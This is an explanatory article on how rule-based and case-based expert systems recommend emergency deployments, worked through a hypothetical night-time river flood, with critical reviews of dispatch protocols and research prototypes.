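# AI expert systems in emergency response: how they recommend deployments, and what happens when officials rely on them

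## What emergency coordinators decide and where software advises them

An expert system is software that applies stored knowledge of a field to the facts of a case and returns advice. In emergency response, the case is an incident, such as a cardiac arrest or a flooded street, and the software recommends a deployment, meaning which crews, vehicles and equipment to send or keep ready. Researchers built the first expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s by writing down what doctors and chemists knew as if–then rules. The term fell out of favor in the 1990s, though ordinary business software continued to use rule engines. Used broadly, the term also covers software that has learned from records of past incidents.

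The software advises two kinds of official. Dispatchers take emergency calls, assign units to them, or do both. Incident commanders run the response at the scene. Most field research on the software measures its use by dispatchers on ordinary days, usually for medical calls. There is little evidence from large disasters, where good advice might matter most.

### From the first call to the arrival of crews

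In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, police chief Ramos describes routine dispatch as a sequence that has hardly changed since the 1980s: someone picks up the phone, types the details into a computer, decides how urgent the call is and sends a police officer. This description is accurate but simplified, because the last two steps involve several separate choices.

When a woman calls to say that her father has collapsed in his kitchen, the dispatcher first has to decide how urgent the call is. Sorting calls or patients by how urgently they need help is called triage, and in this case it depends on whether the man is awake and breathing normally. If the dispatcher ranks the call too low, the man waits longer for help, but ranking it too high takes an ambulance away from a part of town where someone else may need it. The dispatcher then has to decide what help to provide. If the man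 is not breathing, he needs chest compressions at once and a defibrillator soon, and the dispatcher can talk his daughter through the compressions. Some calls need only advice over the telephone and no vehicle.

The type of unit depends on the measure needed, and could be a paramedic ambulance, a basic ambulance, or perhaps a fire engine whose crew carries a defibrillator. Which unit to send depends on where the units are. The nearest ambulance on the map may be on the wrong side of a river, and a crew just finishing at the hospital may arrive before one parked further off. Computer-aided dispatch software helps with this choice by recording calls, tracking units and proposing which to send. The dispatcher must also decide what to keep in reserve. Sending the nearest ambulance leaves its district without cover, so someone has to move another one in or accept the gap. This decision is easy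 to put off because no caller asks for it.

The officer on the first crew to arrive usually takes command until someone more senior gets there. That officer has to answer the same questions at the scene: how bad the incident is, what will work, what else to request and which units to release.

Coordinators have to make these decisions quickly. According to the City of Los Angeles (2026), the state standard is for its police to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, which covers only picking up the phone. The department received 2,948,076 such calls in 2024 and answered 2,400,789 of them. Germany recommends that control centres dispatch units within 90 seconds, which leaves time for a few questions and a quick choice of vehicle. Software that needs a finished incident report before it can advise is of little use in that time. Both time limits are benchmarks for routine work.

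### What a disaster changes

On an ordinary afternoon, a dispatcher can handle calls one at a time and send the best free unit to each. With thirty calls open, this no longer works, because the best unit for the first call may be the only one able to reach the fifth. The dispatcher has to weigh calls against each other, and when units run short, a low-priority call can wait hours for help. Dispatchers also have to decide which units to hold in reserve, which takes little thought on most days but is now one of their hardest decisions.

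Several agencies share the work, often with separate radio channels and separate lists of units. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) describes information in emergencies as fragmented and scattered over many people and technical systems. Damage to the networks makes this worse. When Hurricane Helene interrupted 911 connections in North Carolina in 2024, the network routed calls to neighbouring agencies, so callers reached dispatchers in another area. If a centre loses the signal from its vehicles, its screens show only their old positions. Coordinators also cannot easily tell whether a district from which nobody calls is safe or has no working telephones.

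A further difficulty for software here is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was built on and those in which it is now used. Ten years of records from an ordinary county may include one such night, or none.

### How experienced commanders decide without software

Command manuals describe decision-making as a cycle in which the commander collects information, analyses the situation, draws up options, evaluates them and picks the best. The psychologist Gary Klein studied officers in charge at fires and concluded that experienced ones seldom work that way.

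In the recognition-primed decision model, a fire commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or a sagging roof, and recognises a familiar kind of situation. This brings a typical response to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out in this particular building, looking for where it would go wrong, and acts on it if it holds up. If it doesn't, the commander adjusts it or considers the next response that comes to mind. The commander takes the first workable option without comparing plans side by side, even if a better one exists, because the fire grows during any further search.

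Klein relied heavily on commanders' accounts of past incidents, and people may remember a decision as smoother than it was. Still, the later research that Kern and colleagues review supports a similar conclusion. They give the example of crews in a burning building, who may withdraw on instinct when the heat changes, without working through the physics.

Recognition can fail when an incident looks familiar but is something else. In 2013 firefighters in West, Texas, attacked a fire at a fertiliser depot much as they would attack any structure fire. Ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues use the case but contradict themselves about what the crews knew. They write in one paragraph that the crews knew large quantities of ammonium nitrate were on the site but did not foresee how quickly the fire could set it off, and in the next that information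 about its presence and quantity was not readily available. The difference matters a good deal to anyone designing advice, because crews who did not know about the chemical needed an inventory of the site on their way there, while crews who did know needed help foreseeing the danger.

Kern and colleagues also report that officers at the scene still make little use of decision-support systems. They blame the design of the systems, many of which deliver large amounts of data and are built for a user who will sit down and compare options. This explanation is plausible, but they base it on earlier studies and accident reports rather than a trial of a better system, and their examples are single incidents rather than county-wide disasters. Software is easier to use in dispatch because the dispatcher sits at a desk, asks questions in a more or less fixed order and types in the answers. This probably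 explains some of the difference in how widely the two jobs use software.

### The parts of an expert system

An expert system has a knowledge base, an inference procedure, live inputs and a display. The knowledge base holds the rules, incident records and facts that the system reasons from. For example, it might record that a cardiac arrest requires a defibrillator, that Station 4 has a boat, or that the low bridge floods once the river gauge passes three metres. Live inputs describe the current situation and include the caller's answers, vehicle positions, gauge readings and road closures.

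The inference procedure applies the system's rules or learned model to the facts of the current incident. In a system with written rules, when the conditions of a rule are true, its conclusion becomes a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule. For example, a gauge reading of 3.2 metres yields "low bridge closed", which in turn yields "Station 4 can reach the east bank only by boat". An official who doubts the conclusion can trace it back through the rules. In a system that has learned from records, the procedure is a calculation with numbers fitted to past incidents, and its steps are much harder to follow. The display then shows the official the result, with or without reasons.

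Each part can fail while the others work. Software can recommend the wrong vehicle if it applies a sound rule to a position that is twenty minutes old, and a coordinator may miss a correct recommendation in the corner of a crowded screen.

Dispatch software gives advice if a dispatcher must act on its recommendation before a crew is alerted, and takes automatic action if it alerts the crew by itself. Listing three ambulances with their arrival times is advice. Highlighting the first and waiting for a keystroke is also advice, but accepting is then easier than objecting, which leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it oneself. Alerting the crew unless the dispatcher objects within ten seconds is automatic action, because a dispatcher busy with another caller will let the time pass.

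Intrado (2026), a company that sells 911 technology, holds that a person must expressly approve every step with real consequences, such as sending crews or closing an incident. This principle fits non-emergency lines poorly. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* reports that in Craighead County, an assistant that answers non-emergency calls at first told some people reporting car crashes to file their reports online, although dispatchers there send an officer to any crash. That advice amounted to a decision not to send an officer, made without a dispatcher's involvement.

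### How widely centres use AI, and for what

The most recent figure, published in December 2026 and reported by Carey (2026) in *Survey*, is that 42% of American 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI. It comes from a survey answered by 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure counts centres where a manager is only comparing products as well as those where a tool answers calls every night, so at most 42% have a tool in regular service. Asked where AI should start, respondents named routine tasks such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. They broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers.

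Other similar-sounding figures from 2026 measure different things. Intrado counts people, and reports that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI. Verizon (2026) reports that daily use has almost tripled in a year to nearly 32%, but its figure covers public safety personnel in general, including those who never take a call.

The pressure on emergency call centres to adopt AI comes largely from staff shortages. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites a survey of 1,379 centre staff in which 74% reported open positions. This helps explain why centres adopted AI first on their non-emergency lines. In Utah, 24 of the state's 28 centres have assistants on that line, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*, and non-emergency calls make up 600,000 of the 1.1 million the Salt Lake Valley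 centre receives each year. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an assistant processes up to 40% of calls on the administrative line, according to CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency. These assistants free dispatchers to handle emergencies but do not choose which ambulance to send.

Respondents to a survey that Carey reports put transcription among the first tasks for AI. Transcription software doesn't recommend deployments, but its errors can still affect them, since a misheard street name can send a crew to the wrong place.

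Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has gone a little further. Its non-emergency assistant, Ava, has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*, and the centre is now piloting a second tool, Cora, during real emergencies. Cora logs notes and addresses and displays guides and questions suited to the type of emergency. It is similar to Seattle's live prompts, which suggest actions to dispatchers during calls. This kind of advice concerns how urgent a call is and what action to take. Dispatchers still choose which crew to send, with computer-aided dispatch proposing units.

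Those proposals are older than the current products, and staff may not think of them as AI when answering a survey. The 42% is therefore a poor guide to the share of centres that work with recommended deployments, which could be higher or lower. All of these figures describe everyday operations, not how the tools perform in a disaster.

### A river flood at night

The following county does not exist, and its figures are round ones, chosen so that a reader can check the sums by hand.

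It is 02:10 on a November night. A river has overflowed, and the water level at the upstream gauge is still rising by 20 centimetres an hour. The county has three rescue boats and six ambulances. Five ambulances are busy with patients, and the first will be free at about 02:35. The sixth is the spare. A radio mast on the west bank has lost power, so the dispatcher's screen updates vehicle positions there only when a crew reports by voice.

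Four calls are open:

- At 02:02 a care home with 30 residents reported water coming in on the ground floor.
- At 02:05 a driver rang from a car stuck in moving water at a ford, with one passenger.
- At 02:07 a woman reported that her husband, aged 60, had chest pain. Their street is dry, but only one road leads to it.
- At 02:09 a passer-by reported people on a roof "near the mill". Nobody has confirmed it.

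The boats need the following times, in minutes:

| | Care home | Car at the ford | Roof near the mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Boat 2 | 14 | 30 | 20 |
| Boat 3 | 40 | 45 | 35 |

If a dispatcher takes the calls in order and sends the nearest free boat to each, Boat 1 reaches the care home in 10 minutes, Boat 2 reaches the two people in the car in 30, and Boat 3 reaches the mill in 35. If Boats 1 and 2 are swapped, the care home waits 14 minutes and the people in the car wait 8. The total wait falls from 75 minutes to 57.

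Either plan sends out every boat the county has while the water is still rising. The dispatcher could hold Boat 3 until a second caller confirms that people are on the roof, but if they are there, each minute of delay adds to their 35-minute wait. The spare ambulance is six minutes from the man with chest pain. Once it goes, the county has no other ambulance to send until about 02:35, and Boat 1 could have two cold, wet people out of the car well before then.

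## How written rules produce a recommended deployment

At 02:10 the dispatcher in the flooded county enters the passer-by's report of people on a roof near the mill. A rule-based expert system can turn that entry into a recommended deployment. Suppose the county's knowledge base holds four if–then rules that bear on the report:

1. If people are on a roof and the water is rising, they need water rescue, so send a boat.
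2. If people need water rescue and it is dark, send a helicopter.
3. If the wind exceeds 70 km/h, no helicopter may fly.
4. If people need water rescue and no helicopter may fly, send a second boat.

### Forward chaining

The system starts with four facts. The passer-by has reported people on a roof, the gauge shows rising water, it is night, and a weather station has measured wind of 85 km/h. The system checks these facts against the condition of every rule. If a rule's condition is true, the rule fires, which means the system adds the rule's conclusion to the facts. The system then goes through the rules again.

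| Pass | Rules that fire | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 3 | People need water rescue (one boat); no helicopter may fly |
| Second | 2 and 4 | Send a helicopter; send a second boat |
| Third | None | None |

Rule 2 could not fire in the first pass because the system had not yet established that anyone needed water rescue. Rule 1 supplied that fact, so rule 2 fired in the second pass without the dispatcher entering anything else. The third pass added nothing, so the process stopped. Programmers call this forward chaining because the system works forward from facts to conclusions.

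The system has now concluded both that a helicopter should go and that none may fly. The rule writer can resolve this contradiction by giving each rule a priority. Rule 3 should outrank rule 2, because a crew that flies in too much wind may die, while boats can partly make up for a missing helicopter. The system then drops rule 2's conclusion and recommends two boats. The rule writer could instead add "unless no helicopter may fly" to rule 2, but would then have to add the same words to every other rule that sends a helicopter. Some systems follow whichever conflicting rule comes first in the list, which is risky if nobody chose the order with care.

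A dispatcher who wonders why the system recommends a second boat can trace the advice to rule 4, then to the wind reading and the rising water, and finally to one unconfirmed report from a passer-by. If the wind reading turns out to be an hour old, the dispatcher knows which part of the advice to doubt, though the trace doesn't show whether the rules are any good.

### Scripted questions and response codes

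Dispatch centres have used written rules for decades, mostly as scripted questions. *Structured and Standardized Emergency Call Systems from an Automation Research Perspective* (Franke, Elsenbast and Mentler) traces the practice to the Medical Priority Dispatch System of 1978. In a standardised system like this, the software gives the dispatcher the exact wording of each question. Most questions allow only "yes", "no", "unknown" or "unclear" as an answer, and each answer determines the next question. The questions form a decision tree in which every path ends in a code.

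Dispatchers everywhere start with much the same questions. At Leitstelle Tirol, the dispatch centre for the Austrian state of Tyrol, they ask for the exact location and what has happened, then how old the patient is and whether they are conscious and breathing. If the answers point to a cardiac arrest, dispatchers alert a crew immediately. Otherwise they have time to ask more questions.

In the flood, the dispatcher would ask the woman whose husband has chest pain the questions in protocol 10 of the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which covers chest pain. If she answers that he is not fully alert, the code is 10-D-1. The D stands for a high level of response and the 1 for her answer. The letters run from O (Omega) and A (Alpha) for the least serious problems to E (Echo) for an immediate threat to life. In some standardised systems, the dispatcher can override the result by raising the priority.

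### From a code to a list of units

In *Strukturierte bzw. standardisierte Notrufabfrage*, a review of scripted questioning, Mayr (2020) explains how a centre gets from a code to the vehicles it sends. The centre links each code to a keyword, and each keyword to a list of units that it has agreed in advance. The list may or may not follow the recommendation of the company that sells the questions, so two centres that ask identical questions can send different crews to the same patient.

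A pre-planned list is a rule whose condition is the keyword. For a house fire, the list might specify two fire engines, a ladder and an ambulance. Computer-aided dispatch then looks for free units of the listed types, often the closest ones, and the dispatcher accepts or rejects the proposal. Mayr notes that when a deployment does not suit the situation crews find, they often blame the questions, although the list may be at fault.

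These lists work best when enough vehicles are free. In the flood, the list for chest pain might specify one ambulance, and the software would propose the county's last free one, six minutes away. It would make the same proposal if six ambulances were free. It would treat the last ambulance differently only if someone had written another rule for that before the flood.

### Rules that choose the next question

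Decision trees have trouble with facts that arrive out of order. Callers often give the most important facts in their first sentence, but the dispatcher may have to wait until the software reaches the right question before entering them. In *Execution of Knowledge-Intensive Processes by Utilizing Ontology-Based Reasoning* (2021), Rietzke, Maletzki and colleagues replaced the tree with rules that work on an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and how they relate.

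In Rietzke and colleagues' system, each question is linked to the facts it requires and the facts it can supply. The software uses these links to work out which questions are still worth asking. It also works backwards from the decision the dispatcher has to make to the facts that would help with it. If callers report that they are ill themselves, for example, the system infers that the patient is conscious and drops the question about responsiveness. Rietzke and colleagues note that a smartwatch that detects a fall can supply answers to seven of the dispatcher's nine most important questions when the call begins, and their system can take in all seven at once.

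Several of the same researchers later worked on SPELL, a German project to build a shared software platform for control centres. Grumbach, Winzig and Bergmann describe its ontology in *Towards a Case-Based Support for Responding Emergency Calls*. Experts helped to build the ontology by hand, and it contains more than 1,000 concepts, organised around incidents, affected people, affected objects, measures and resources. It also covers public information such as weather and water levels, which the flood rules would need.

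Medical experts helped to write SPELL's rules. When shortness of breath, cough and fever occur together, one rule alerts the dispatcher to pneumonia as a suspected diagnosis. Further rules are needed to recommend a vehicle. *Towards Hybrid Intelligent Support Systems for Emergency Call Handling* (Maletzki, Grumbach and colleagues, 2023) proposes rules for nearly all of the steps, from identifying the suspected event and its risks to determining the necessary measures and resources. The output of one rule can be the input to the next.

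In SPELL, unlike in the flood example, the dispatcher may have to confirm a conclusion before it enters the record of the call. This could stop a mistaken diagnosis from affecting later steps, but every confirmation takes attention away from the caller.

SPELL also draws on past incidents, but one of its rules overrides them. If a patient lacks vital signs and the most similar past case involved neither an emergency vehicle nor a helicopter, the system still recommends one. Grumbach and colleagues took this rule from the Kaiserslautern control centre's guide for dispatchers. Their paper and the one by Maletzki and colleagues describe designs and a prototype, mainly for everyday medical calls, and neither reports a test with dispatchers on live calls.

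### Where rules break

The four flood rules give bad advice. They recommend sending the two nearest boats, Boats 1 and 2, to the mill, where they would arrive after 15 and 20 minutes. That would leave only Boat 3, which is 40 minutes from the care home and 45 from the car at the ford. The rules recommend nothing for the care home, because its 30 residents are on the ground floor and rule 1 applies only to people on a roof. Any dispatcher would see the problem, but nobody had written a rule to address it.

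Rule writers can add rules for care homes and cars, but they can't anticipate every situation. Rietzke and colleagues argue that a decision tree covering everything that might have happened to a caller would be too large to design or maintain. Franke and colleagues point out that when a call fits no branch, the dispatcher suddenly has to manage without the software. This tends to happen on the most unusual calls, when dispatchers would most want help.

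Applying rules also requires definite facts, and callers are often vague. Mayr reports a study by Riou of calls about patients who, according to the crews, had suffered a cardiac arrest. When dispatchers asked whether the patient was breathing normally, 64% of the callers said yes. Of these, 44% added something like "but he's gasping". Such additions often point to an arrest, but dispatchers frequently missed them. Training can help dispatchers notice them, and so can a definition of abnormal breathing that lists gasping and strange noises, like the one in the Medical Priority Dispatch System. The other 56% gave a plain yes, so a dispatcher could follow the script perfectly and still record the wrong answer.

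When a caller has several complaints, the dispatcher has to pick one as the main problem before the questions can continue. In *Anrufgründe bei medizinischen Notfällen*, Hippler, Ristau and colleagues used a random sample of medical calls to model these complex reasons for calling. Such a model could give future systems better input than a single main complaint.

Even a good rule goes out of date. The state fire service school in Hesse publishes written procedures for the state's dispatchers, and the change log of HLFS (2022) lists a new question about glucagon pens, which treat dangerously low blood sugar, and a new procedure for threatened suicide. The school warns that only the online version is current, so a printout beside the telephone may contain an old rule. The local facts in the knowledge base also need updating. If a boat moves to another station and nobody records the change,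 a sound rule will still send the crew to the old station.

New medical knowledge can make the rules much more complicated. In 2018, according to Mayr, the German company NOAS built an Austrian stroke scale into its questions. The dispatcher scores the patient's face, arms and speech. If the total is zero, the questioning ends with "unclear neurological symptoms". If it is one or more, the dispatcher asks two more questions, about leg weakness and the direction of the patient's gaze. The system combines the score with the time since the symptoms began, and a centre can decide, for example, to send an emergency team at four points or more. Mayr was still waiting for evaluations of such changes when she wrote.

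Finally, two sensible rules can give a poor result together. Suppose the county adds a fifth rule, that in wind above 70 km/h every boat must have another boat alongside. Rule 4 has already added a second boat to the one that rule 1 sends to the mill. The system might count these two boats as each other's escort, or it might add an escort for each and recommend four boats when the county has only three. The people who wrote rules 4 and 5 may never have spoken to each other. With 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs to check, and some problems appear only when three rules apply together.

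### The dispute over standardised questioning

Many German dispatchers have resisted standardised questioning because they find it inflexible and feel it leaves them too little room for judgement. Mayr writes that standardised systems are not yet in use everywhere in the German-speaking countries. Grumbach and colleagues cite her for the stronger claim that Germany does not use them at all because of these objections. ÄLRD-Ausschuss Bayern's *Empfehlung Strukturierte Notrufabfrage* (2017), a recommendation by Bavaria's emergency medical directors, did find that no centre in that state used a system whose results anyone could evaluate.

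Use has grown since. Franke and colleagues report that the share of German centres with no system fell from about half in 2018 to about 31% in 2022. Their figures combine standardised systems with structured ones, which suggest an order of questions but let the dispatcher depart from it and choose the code. This growth therefore doesn't show that dispatchers have come to accept fixed scripts.

German dispatch centres told researchers that the systems worked poorly with language barriers, uncooperative callers, calls from professionals, fires and patients with vague symptoms. Some also complained that nobody had properly validated the products on sale. A looser guide that lets dispatchers skip questions avoids some of these problems, but dispatchers sometimes forget to ask important ones.

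The first argument for standardised questions is consistency. Mayr gave three equally qualified dispatchers the case of a 14-year-old boy whose temperature had been 41.6°C for an hour. One would have sent an ambulance, another an ambulance with high urgency, and the third an emergency team. None of them asked whether the boy was conscious and breathing. If they had used a standardised system correctly, all three would have reached the same answer.

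The recommendation would depend on the product. In the same case, with no other symptoms, the NOAS system recommends an emergency team, while the Medical Priority Dispatch System recommends an ambulance at a lower urgency. Mayr explains that NOAS relies more on diagnoses and the other system on symptoms. So standardised questions can make a centre's decisions consistent, but those decisions may still be wrong. Because the rules are written down, doctors can at least examine the disagreement and change the rule.

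Scripted questioning is also easier to audit. The software records each question and answer with the time, so a supervisor can check whether the dispatcher followed the script. This record may be kept longer than the recording of the call, which matters if an investigation begins months later. Mayr argues that when dispatchers question callers as they see fit, nobody documents the quality of the questioning, so nobody can measure it. She works in training and quality at Leitstelle Tirol, which has always used standardised questions, and this may help explain her enthusiasm for them.

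There is some evidence that systems of either kind improve deployments. Germany sends emergency doctors to the most serious cases, and Franke and colleagues cite a study of 24 centres in which the rate of these deployments fell by more than 10% in ten centres and rose in only two after a system was introduced. Paramedics at the scene also called for a doctor less often, which makes it less likely that the rate fell because dispatchers were missing serious cases. The study covered routine medical calls, so it doesn't show how well scripted questions work when thirty calls are waiting.

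Inexperienced dispatchers probably gain the most from a script, because it reminds them to ask about breathing and makes it harder to settle on a diagnosis too soon. Experts told Grumbach and colleagues that settling too soon is a common problem even among experienced staff, although there were only four interviews. But a centre with a good script may hire people with less medical knowledge, or let its staff lose what they have, which would leave them less able to cope when a call doesn't fit the script. Franke and colleagues therefore propose improving structured systems with software that takes over more or less of the work as the situation requires, but they have not yet tested this.

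## How a new incident is matched to stored ones

No boat went to the care home under the four flood rules because nobody had written a rule for it. A record of an earlier flood in which crews cleared a care home might have helped. Case-based reasoning means finding the most similar past incidents and adapting what crews did in them. Each stored incident is called a case, and the collection that the software searches is its case base.

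Engineers adopted the method partly because rules were hard to maintain. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes a rule-based system that General Dynamics built in the 1980s to help choose valves for ships' pipelines. It worked well at first but poorly on problems its rules did not cover, and the rules were hard to keep up to date. The company then built a case-based system, which handled 20,000 problems between December 1990 and September 1991 and cut costs by about 10%. The method suits a shipyard because similar problems recur and an engineer soon finds out whether a valve fits. Serious floods are rarer, and a dispatcher may never learn whether the deployment was a good one.

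### Who does what in the four steps

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Grumbach and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Trier University, built a prototype to show how software and a dispatcher might share these steps on medical calls. It works from stored cases instead of rules like SPELL's.

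The dispatcher questions the caller and enters the answers into the software, which excludes every past case of a different incident type and scores the rest for similarity to the new incident. This saves time, but some incidents fit more than one type. The driver stuck at the ford could count as a traffic accident or as a "person in predicament", and a dispatcher who chooses one will not see the cases filed under the other.

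In the reuse step, the software proposes the measure and vehicle type from the most similar case, but adjusts the number of vehicles to one for each affected person. If the caller gives details about individuals, it runs a separate search for each of them. Grumbach and colleagues give the example of a crash with four people. The software proposes defibrillation and an ambulance for a 41-year-old woman without vital signs, and a transport vehicle for a 14-year-old girl. It proposes two more transport vehicles for the other two people, about whom it has no details.

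In the revision step, the dispatcher accepts the proposal or chooses something else. After the call, the centre can retain the finished case for future searches or discard it. Grumbach and colleagues only sketch these last two steps and don't say who decides which cases to keep.

Experienced fire commanders mentally rehearse a familiar response before acting on it. Case-based software can test a plan in a comparable way only if it has a simulation to run it in. Without one, the dispatcher has to spot any problems with the plan.

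### Scoring similarity

Suppose the county's software searches for a match to the report of people on a roof near the mill. The water there is 1.2 metres deep, it is about two in the morning, and nobody knows how many people are on the roof. The case base holds two past floods. Flood A needed one boat and flood B needed two.

The software compares the floods one attribute at a time and scores each comparison from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (a perfect match). For water depth, the county might divide the difference by two metres and subtract the result from 1. The water was 1.4 metres deep in flood A, which scores 0.9, and 1.8 metres deep in flood B, which scores 0.7. Two times of day can be at most 12 hours apart. Flood A also happened at about two in the morning, so it scores 1.0. Flood B happened at about eight in the evening, six hours away, which is half the maximum, so it scores 0.5.

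Each attribute also has a weight that reflects its importance:

| | Weight | Flood A | Flood B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water depth | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| People trapped | 0.3 | unknown | unknown |
| Time of day | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The overall similarity is an average in which the heavier attributes count for more:

similarity = sum of (weight × attribute similarity) ÷ sum of the weights

Both sums include only the attributes whose values the software has. For flood A, this gives (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.0) ÷ 0.7, or 0.93. For flood B, it gives (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 0.7, or 0.64. Flood A is clearly the closer match, so the software recommends one boat.

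Then a second caller reports ten people on the roof. Flood A trapped two people and flood B trapped ten. If the county divides differences in the number of people trapped by ten, flood A scores 0.2 on this attribute and flood B scores 1.0. The weights now add up to 1, and the new totals are 0.71 for flood A and 0.75 for flood B, so the software changes its recommendation to two boats.

Grumbach and colleagues also leave unknown values out of the score, reasoning that assuming either a good match or a bad one would distort it. But this has the same effect as assuming that the unknown attribute matches as well as the known ones do on average. For flood A, this meant assuming 0.93 where the true value was 0.2. In the extreme case, an incident that matches on the time of day and has no other known attribute gets a perfect score. The display could warn the dispatcher by showing how much of the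 total weight the known attributes carry, which was 0.7 before the second call.

Another weakness of a weighted average is that it scores each attribute separately, even though the attributes of an emergency depend on one another. Deep water tends to trap more people, so the average partly counts the same fact twice. Half a metre of water may also matter far more in a care home than in a car park. Mérida Campos and Rollón identified this weakness in *CBR and MBR techniques*, a review of methods for RIMSAT, a European project on decision support for safety-critical incidents. They suggested calculating the weights with a model of how the attributes affect one another.

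### Choosing the next question

In the flood, the number of people on the roof changed the recommendation, so a dispatcher would want to ask about it early. Grumbach and colleagues designed a procedure that suggests such questions. The software first determines whether it has to recommend a measure or, if the dispatcher has already entered one, only a type of vehicle. It then compares the past cases that score within 5% of the best match. If they all lead to the same recommendation, it suggests no question. If their recommendations differ, it lists the attributes that are unknown in the current call but recorded in at least one of those cases, and suggests asking about the one that best separates the cases. The dispatcher decides whether to ask, and a new answer starts another search.

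In one example, the patient is a 41-year-old woman with chest discomfort and vertigo. Three past cases match hers almost equally well, with scores of 0.74 or 0.75. Two of those patients needed only transport. The third, a diabetic with a silent heart attack, needed emergency medication. Following the best match alone could leave a heart attack untreated, so the software suggests asking about diabetes.

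Grumbach and colleagues have not decided how the software should choose which attribute to ask about. One option is to use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. When two of three cases lead to transport and one to medication, the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. Asking about diabetes would remove all of it, assuming that patients whose records don't mention diabetes don't have it. Asking about shortness of breath would remove only 0.25 bits, because one of the two breathless patients needed transport and the other medication. Asking for the suspected diagnosis would also remove all the uncertainty, but a caller can't provide it. A working system would therefore need information on which facts callers can supply.

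The example also shows that the system may base a question on little evidence. Only one stored patient record links diabetes to medication, and the other two may not mention diabetes because nobody asked about it.

Grumbach and colleagues chose the 5% margin to keep dispatchers from settling on one explanation too soon, but in the flood it would have the opposite effect. Before the second call, flood A scored 0.93, so only cases above about 0.88 would stay in the comparison, and flood B, at 0.64, would drop out. The one remaining case needed one boat, so the software would find no disagreement between cases and would not suggest asking how many people were on the roof.

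One way to avoid this is to calculate the lowest and highest score each case could reach once the missing answer arrives. Flood A could score from 0.65 to 0.95, and flood B from 0.45 to 0.75. These ranges overlap, so the answer could reverse the order, and the question is worth asking. But many more cases would stay in the comparison and the software would suggest more questions, which is a problem in a centre that aims to dispatch within 90 seconds.

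Grumbach and colleagues ran their prototype on a few example calls they had modelled with experts and found that it at least partially met their requirements. They had not yet asked experts to rate its recommendations in simulated calls. They also had not built the part that decides what to show when the rules and the past cases disagree, or worked out how to fit the recommendations into the dispatcher's screen.

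### A comparison with commanders' choices

Ramos (2016), who is not the police chief quoted earlier, went further by comparing case-based recommendations with what commanders had sent. His master's thesis, *Decision Support System for Emergency Management*, was part of THEMIS, a Portuguese project to build decision support for humanitarian emergencies. Portugal's civil protection authority supplied records of 3,207 incidents, and 3,202 remained after he removed those with missing data.

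Each record described an incident by seven attributes: its location, type and duration, how many organisations took part, how many responders and how many civilians became casualties, and how many hectares burned. From these, the software had to infer how many vehicles and people to send.

Ramos calculated the weights from the data. He used a small neural network, a model trained by adjusting its numbers to fit past examples, to test which attributes helped predict the response. He repeated the selection 50 times and gave each attribute a weight equal to the share of runs that kept it, so an attribute kept in 40 runs would get a weight of 0.8. He ran the whole procedure twice, once adding attributes one at a time and once starting with all seven and removing them. The two methods gave very different weights to casualties, which suggests that weights calculated from data aren't necessarily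 more objective than weights chosen by experts.

He then tested the software on three incidents. For the first, using one set of weights, the software found 11 past incidents that tied for the best match. Their responses involved one or two vehicles and one to five people. Using the other set, it found a single best match, whose response differed from the commander's.

Ramos reports that about 90% of the software's answers included the commander's choice, though none gave that choice as the only answer. This is weak evidence because there were only 12 answers (three incidents, two sets of weights and two quantities), and an answer such as "one to five people" will include the right number for many small incidents.

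The test also gave the software information that a dispatcher wouldn't have at the start of an incident, such as how long it would last and how many hectares would burn. The number of organisations that took part is a bigger problem, because it was one of the most influential attributes and is itself part of the response the software was meant to predict.

Ramos also treats the commanders' choices inconsistently. He assumes they were right when he counts agreement, but he later concludes from the disagreements that none of the three made the right decision, and he takes this as proof that they need decision support. He would have needed to know what each response achieved to tell who was right. THEMIS was meant for crises, but all the matched incidents he reports in detail needed only one or two vehicles, so the results concern everyday work.

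### What incident records leave out

Ramos suspected that his case base contained bad decisions, because no expert had reviewed it beforehand. The similarity formula can't detect them because it compares only the circumstances of two incidents, not what happened after the crews went out. If people drowned in flood A because one boat was too few, flood A would still score 0.93 and the software would recommend one boat.

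*A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) defines a case as a problem, its solution and the result. Incident records often lack the result. The attributes Grumbach and colleagues list don't include how the patient fared. The Portuguese records did count casualties, but Ramos used the counts to describe incidents rather than to judge the responses.

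Results can also arrive late. Aamodt and Plaza note that it may take hours or months to learn whether a medical treatment worked, and they recommend marking a new case as "non-evaluated" until then. For an ambulance call, the hospital is likely to learn the result first, so a dispatch centre would need the hospital's records to complete its own record of the case.

Even complete results can mislead. Suppose crews used one boat in each of ten small floods and saved everyone in nine, then used three boats in each of ten large floods and saved everyone in six. Software that chose deployments by their past results would recommend one boat, although the three-boat deployments had worse results because the floods were more dangerous.

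Near misses are even harder to find in the records. If a crew crosses the low bridge five minutes before the river covers it, the record will show an ordinary journey. After several such nights, the case base would make the route look safe. Aamodt and Plaza recommend storing failures so that the software can warn against repeating them, but a near miss enters the case base only if the crew reports it. People who needed help but couldn't get through to the centre may leave no record.

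The software can also repeat a deployment that was larger than needed. The prototype that Grumbach and colleagues built uses the total number of units sent to an incident, without recording when each one left. This helps if a dispatcher first sent too few units and added more later, because the software will propose the full number at once next time. But if a dispatcher sent three units as a precaution and two turned back, the software will propose three again. If the next dispatcher accepts and the centre retains the case, two stored incidents will seem to support sending three.

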